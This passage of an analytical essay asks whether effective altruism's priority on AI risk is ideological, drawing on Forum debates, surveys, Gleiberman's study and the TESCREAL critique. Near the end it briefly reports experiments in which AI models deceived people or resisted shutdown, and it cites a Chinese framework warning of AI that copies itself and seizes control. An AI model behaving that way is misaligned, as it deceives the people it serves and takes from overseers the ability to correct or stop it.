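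Some of the evidence is much weaker. Besceli cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 per cent of respondents said EA is an ideology. The respondents were self-selected, so the figure doesn't measure what members in general believe. The question was also ambiguous. People could have said yes because they thought EA had a shared outlook or because they thought its members had stopped caring about evidence. The claim that experienced members are leaving is based mostly on people Besceli knows.

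### The replies to Besceli

The head of CEA's growth work replied under Besceli's post that continuing to ask the question is important, but that people benefit only when someone acts on an answer. CEA needs numbers to find out whether people are acting, and every available number has drawbacks. This is a fair defence of measuring something, but it doesn't answer the complaint about this particular measure, which credits an organiser when a member accepts the expected answer but not when a member finds a good reason to reject it.

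Tristan Katz, who helps with EA groups in Switzerland, made the more ambitious defence, describing EA as a project of answering the question and acting on the answer. A science teacher tells students how cells work and why greenhouse gases warm the planet, while still encouraging them to question things, and might urge some of them to become climate scientists. Katz sees no problem with community builders steering people into AI safety in the same way.

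Another commenter asked whether EA's answers are as well established as those of cell biology. Katz conceded that they aren't and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer match. A sceptic replied that the classic arguments about AI catastrophe fall well short of that standard too, since many economists reject them. Nobody in the exchange raised a further problem with the analogy, which is that schools don't usually pay science teachers according to how many of their pupils go into climate science. If they did, parents would be right to be suspicious of the teachers' careers advice, even if everything they taught about the climate was true. Katz's defence of teaching conclusions therefore doesn't address Besceli's main worry, which was about the incentives of the people teaching them.

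Koehler gave a different reason for the change in mood. People who expect powerful AI soon feel they have less time to debate and more need to act while still uncertain. Koehler agreed that this weakens the sense of "EA as a question" and thought it reasonable to be sad about that, but considered the change legitimate because EA has always been about doing good as well as thinking about it. This argument is hard to dispute for anyone who expects powerful AI soon, but to someone who doubts that, it amounts to ending the debate by assuming the claim they wanted to debate.

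Koehler also disputed the diagnosis. Long-standing members may have stopped posting on the Forum or going to local groups, Koehler said, but the ones Koehler knows still donate, do the work and argue with each other about how to do the most good. Another commenter cited survey data from 2024, which was mixed. Overall satisfaction with the community had stayed stable, and people who joined in different years were about equally likely to expect to remain, but those who joined earlier were less satisfied. The survey predates CEA's growth plan, so it can't show the plan's effects.

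One commenter thought that the rest of EA might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and saw this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members take. Others thought this exaggerated. One of them said that Anthropic accounts for a tiny share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends, though many people in EA were hoping Anthropic's stock market flotation would bring their causes a lot of money. If it does, CEA may get the wider range of funders it wants, but much of the new money would come from people who made their fortunes in AI.

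A few commenters looked for a way to remove the incentive Besceli had described. One, a Quaker, suggested that established members pay for their own local groups. Quakers pay administrators to handle the practical work and leave the direction of the group to volunteers, so nobody's salary depends on what the members come to believe. A commenter who had argued for something similar in London said the main obstacle was the paid organisers rather than the donors, because the organisers already had guaranteed salaries from foundations and saw no reason to give them up.

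## Whether the priority given to AI risk is ideological

People who call EA an ideology can mean two quite different things. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a connected set of beliefs and habits of attention through which a group sees the world, and having one is no fault. In the critical sense, the word is an accusation. The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three versions of it in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), which he called epistemic, functional and genetic. Applied to AI risk, each needs different evidence:

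- The beliefs are false or unsupported. A critic who says this has to answer the arguments that AI is dangerous. Facts about the people who accept those arguments aren't enough.
- The beliefs serve someone's power. It isn't enough that somebody benefits, since makers of solar panels benefit from climate science. The critic has to show that the benefit helps explain why people hold the belief or why it spreads.
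- People hold the beliefs for reasons other than evidence, such as loyalty or the hope of a job. The critic has to show that they would probably believe the same thing if the evidence were different.

### Fodor's test case

Fodor's 2019 reply to Toner uses "ideology" in the neutral sense. On this account, an ideology favours some questions over others and has preferred theories and methods for answering them. As a result, its followers take some answers seriously and find others uninteresting or implausible. Libertarians, for example, ask how an event affects individual freedom, look for ways governments restrict that freedom, and distrust arguments that state intervention makes society more efficient or more equal.

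EA has the first mark because other moral traditions would start from different questions. On the second, Fodor thought EA researchers relied almost entirely on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and neglected sociology, ethnography and history. One commenter agreed about sociology but pointed out that Open Philanthropy had commissioned several historical case studies.

For the third mark, Fodor took the usual argument for AI safety and rebuilt it for three causes that EA had hardly examined.

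| Cause | Who takes it seriously | What is at stake | What few people work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Most AI experts think superhuman AI is possible, perhaps within decades | Possibly human extinction | Reducing the risks |
| Replacing capitalism | Many experts on politics and sociology | Vast suffering and exploitation | Designing practical alternatives |
| Studying religion | A sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God | Perhaps an eternity of suffering for people with the wrong beliefs | Weighing the evidence for different religions |
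| Resource depletion | Many scientists | Whether civilisation can last | Planning long-term responses |

The parallel is not exact, because Fodor's version of the AI argument includes the claim that people can do something now to reduce the danger, and the other three arguments have no matching step. Such a step would be hard to supply for religion, which philosophers have debated for centuries without agreeing.

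Fodor's complaint was that EA researchers had never considered these causes seriously enough to reject them, not that they should have adopted them. A search of the Forum for "resource depletion" found nothing, and 80,000 Hours linked only to a short article of general views. The subjects weren't too strange for EA, since the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on existential risk, had studied whether microscopic black holes might destroy the Earth.

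Another commenter knew of work that Fodor had missed, including an 80,000 Hours podcast on alternatives to capitalism and an environmental group within EA with hundreds of members. The commenter also pointed out that global poverty was still the most popular single cause in the movement's own survey. That is good evidence that not all members were preoccupied with new technology, but Fodor's complaint was mostly about the research organisations.

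The commenter also argued that AI safety stands out from the other three because a safe superintelligence could solve the other problems. This argument singles out AI only for someone who already expects such a system to arrive and work as hoped. A socialist could reply that an economy without the profit motive would develop AI more carefully.

Fodor seems right that EA is an ideology in the neutral sense. The first commenter said so, and another suggested that EA could be an ideology with open-mindedness and scepticism among its highest values.

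### What members prioritise

AI risk has become a higher priority in EA since Fodor wrote. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated the early EA surveys, but by 2024 about 70 per cent of respondents rated each of the two causes as a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35 per cent, global health and poverty for 30 per cent, and animal welfare for 21 per cent.

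Survey respondents also said how they thought EA should divide its resources. On average, they gave about 37 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to animals. Highly engaged members gave 39 per cent to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to helping people in the near term. Less engaged members gave 30 per cent to longtermist causes and 46 per cent to helping people in the near term.

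Effective altruists disagree about AI. Survey respondents were also split on whether effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good. But the survey's list of causes includes neither capitalism nor religion, so it measures disagreement only among the options EA already takes seriously.

### Gleiberman's two levels

Highly engaged members may favour longtermist causes because they have heard more of the arguments. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) gives a less flattering explanation. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading EA's online discussions without taking part. The study draws on 4,836 texts from a collection of more than 12,000.

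Gleiberman concludes that EA's leaders addressed two audiences from the start. They presented EA to the public and to newcomers as a way of fighting global poverty, while its core members were already working on AI and existential risk. Both groups could use the same words with different meanings. For example, newcomers took "impartiality" to mean that a child in Africa counts as much as a child next door, while core members took it mainly to mean that a person born in a million years counts as much as one alive today.

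Gleiberman calls such words "glittering generalities", a term that a 1939 study of propaganda used for vague words that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means. Gleiberman sees the same vagueness in definitions of EA that fit Toner's question. With such a definition, leaders accused of misleading people about poverty could answer that they had only ever promised to do good.

Some of the evidence is strong. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of CEA, spoke to the media about ending poverty while writing a dissertation about the far future. Jonas Vollmer, whose organisation raised money for EA charities, said in 2018 that the organisation prioritised long-term causes but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". CEA pictured its outreach as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom.

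A commenter on the Forum replied that the ambiguity is inherent in EA, because the same question leads to malaria nets or to AI safety depending on one's assumptions about the far future, as in the earlier $1 million example. This explains how such different programmes can share a name, but Vollmer's remark is needed to explain why the public heard mostly about one of them.

Starting with the easier example isn't dishonest in itself. Toner recommended much the same order in 2022, and 80,000 Hours had openly ranked AI first for years. Gleiberman describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight" and relies on material that anyone could read. One member quoted in the study took several years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped". But a newcomer has a real grievance if organisers let them keep believing something false about where their money or work is going.

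Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with each other, partly because CEA coaches people who speak to the press. That choice is reasonable, but it makes motives hard to establish. Gleiberman also prioritized posts by leaders and posts about outreach, where one would expect people to discuss tactics. Such posts can show that leaders hoped newcomers would move from poverty to AI, but not why a particular newcomer did.

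Surveys don't settle the question either. Among members who had changed cause, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That fits Gleiberman's funnel, but it would also fit people hearing a good argument and changing their minds. The survey also leaves out people who heard the argument, thought it was weak and left. Researchers could learn more by following a group of newcomers for several years, including those who leave, and asking what did or didn't persuade them.

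In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) drew on 46 earlier interviews with people in EA and related movements, and 15 new ones, for their work on AI safety. They interpret the debates over the shift towards AI as a dispute within EA rather than a sign that its thinking is fundamentally flawed. Their interviewees were often critical of EA's methods. One doubted the large expected values behind longtermism because "they are kind of like magic numbers". Another said that trials cost a lot and often show little, and thought people had "gotten tired of that level of rigour".

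The second remark is more worrying. If some members turned to causes like AI partly because trials were expensive and disappointing, that reason had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. But we can't tell from one interviewee's impression how common this was.

### Whether the belief serves power

Gleiberman has "no doubt" that people in EA sincerely believe they are doing good. That doesn't answer the charge about power, since people can sincerely hold a belief that suits someone else. In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*, Gleiberman calls the movement "ideological and interest-driven" and points to funders with investments in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI, argues in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that EA is driving AI research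 and creating a race to build harmful systems.

Fear of AI could hurt or help people who invest in it. If voters think AI could kill everyone, governments may restrict it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to spread the worry, wants AI research paused indefinitely. But the same fear can help a company by making its product sound immensely powerful, and by giving people who think somebody will build AGI anyway a reason to build it first.

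The dates in Gleiberman's own history suggest that the belief did not originate with money. In 2004 Toby Ord, who co-founded CEA, was already writing with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk and led the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2007 Carl Shulman, later an influential thinker in EA, had set out nearly the same agenda that longtermists have today. GiveWell did not begin looking for riskier projects to fund, with the support of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, until 2011.

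So Moskovitz's money didn't create the belief, but it may have greatly affected how far the belief spread. That is reason enough to take the charge of ideology seriously, especially if Anthropic's employees become major donors. To prove the charge, a critic would still need to show that funders backed the belief because it suited their interests rather than because they were convinced of it.

### AI safety as a community

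Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study how the belief spreads. They describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They look at its forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

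They illustrate this with an imaginary student interested in the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Eventually the student realises that the community behind these decisions also has a growing influence on companies, universities and governments.

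Much of this would be true of any young field. Climate scientists also read the same books and hire each other's students. The critics have a community too. Ahmed and colleagues published in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the issue's editors argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what mainstream computer science can publish. It matters more whether outsiders check the community's work and whether its members change their minds when the outsiders find mistakes.

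The evidence is mixed. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers and other legal advocates working on existential risk, draws on 53 interviews and describes norms of admitting uncertainty and supporting dissent. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths.

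In 2022 the Future Fund, set up with money from Bankman-Fried's exchange, estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI and suffer extinction or a similar disaster. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7 per cent or up to 35.

An organisation that didn't care about evidence would be unlikely to offer this prize. But the fund would decide for itself whether an argument had changed its mind, and it asked for entries mainly on EA and AI safety forums. The fund dissolved when FTX collapsed, so nobody learned how readily it would have paid.

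### The TESCREAL argument

In the same issue of *First Monday*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the belief further back. They group EA with six other movements or schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits. Extropians and cosmists hope for new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect AI to surpass human intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to improve how people reason.

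In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, she and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. According to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, advances in genetic engineering in the 1990s led to a second wave of eugenics, whose supporters hoped to improve people within a single generation and denied sharing the first wave's prejudices. Gebru and Torres doubt that denial and treat the TESCREAL movements as an example of the second wave.

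In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders would find surprising. But people can share assumptions without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree even though both accept elections and free speech. Someone in EA can also worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

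Brennan also says the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether this is true depends on how much a donation reduces the risk. In the earlier example, the charity saved 200 people with $1 million. With 8 billion people alive, a project that used the same money to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40 million would also save 200 expected lives, without counting anyone in the future. If it lowered the chance by more than that, a donor who goes by expected lives should choose it whether or not they accept longtermism. If it lowered the chance by much less, the choice would depend on how much weight the donor gives to future people.

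So Brennan is right about people who think AI is very dangerous and that donations can noticeably reduce the danger. But in the 2024 survey, members who accepted longtermist ideas tended to rate AI risk higher, so the philosophy probably does influence many of those members' ratings.

### Origins and truth

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed the randomised experiment, was a committed eugenicist. Trials of malaria nets depend on his method, but his politics don't make the nets less effective. To find out whether AI is dangerous, people have to study AI and the arguments about it.

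The origin of a belief matters to someone who relies on other people's judgment. If ten doctors recommend an operation, their agreement seems like strong support. It is much weaker support if nine of them only repeated what the tenth had told them, although the operation may still be a good idea. Most people can't assess the technical case about AI themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask how many of the experts reached their view independently.

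### Warnings from outside EA

The worry itself is older than EA. Bliss traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of a "catastrophe" in which capable machines came to dominate people.

More recent warnings are harder to separate from EA. Bliss notes that the three most-cited AI researchers signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Bliss also cites a survey in which about half of AI experts put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent or more. But the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, have both received EA funding.

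Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023. Gebru said that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and noted that he cited Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). The citation is a fair reason to doubt that Bengio's warning was wholly independent. But if anyone persuaded by the argument for AI risk counts as part of the bundle, no expert outside it can ever support that argument.

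In September 2024, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, also warned about AI risk. The list of possible future risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* includes AI systems that copy themselves, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

The committee presumably didn't reach this view out of an impartial desire to do the most good. The Chinese government has its own reasons to fear a technology that nobody controls, and perhaps to want more control over the companies that make it. So the framework is good evidence that people can take the danger seriously without sharing EA's moral outlook.

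The framework is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because EA may have influenced it indirectly. EA donors have spent years funding research and advocacy on AI risk, and Chinese officials, like Bengio, can read Bostrom. The fear of machines taking control is little evidence for or against that influence, since Wiener expressed it in 1960 but Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped keep people discussing it.

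Tests on existing AI models are more useful evidence. In some experiments, models have deceived people or resisted being shut down. Researchers in the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe ran many of these tests, but sceptics can repeat them, whereas they had no similar way to check most of the arguments of 2014. Anyone who still says the fear is unsupported has to address these results as well as the philosophical arguments.

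EA's case for putting AI risk first has always depended partly on how few people were working on it, so even independent agreement that AI is dangerous wouldn't show that EA should prioritize it. If governments and large companies now spend heavily on reducing that risk, an extra donation may achieve less than it once did, and another cause could deserve priority.
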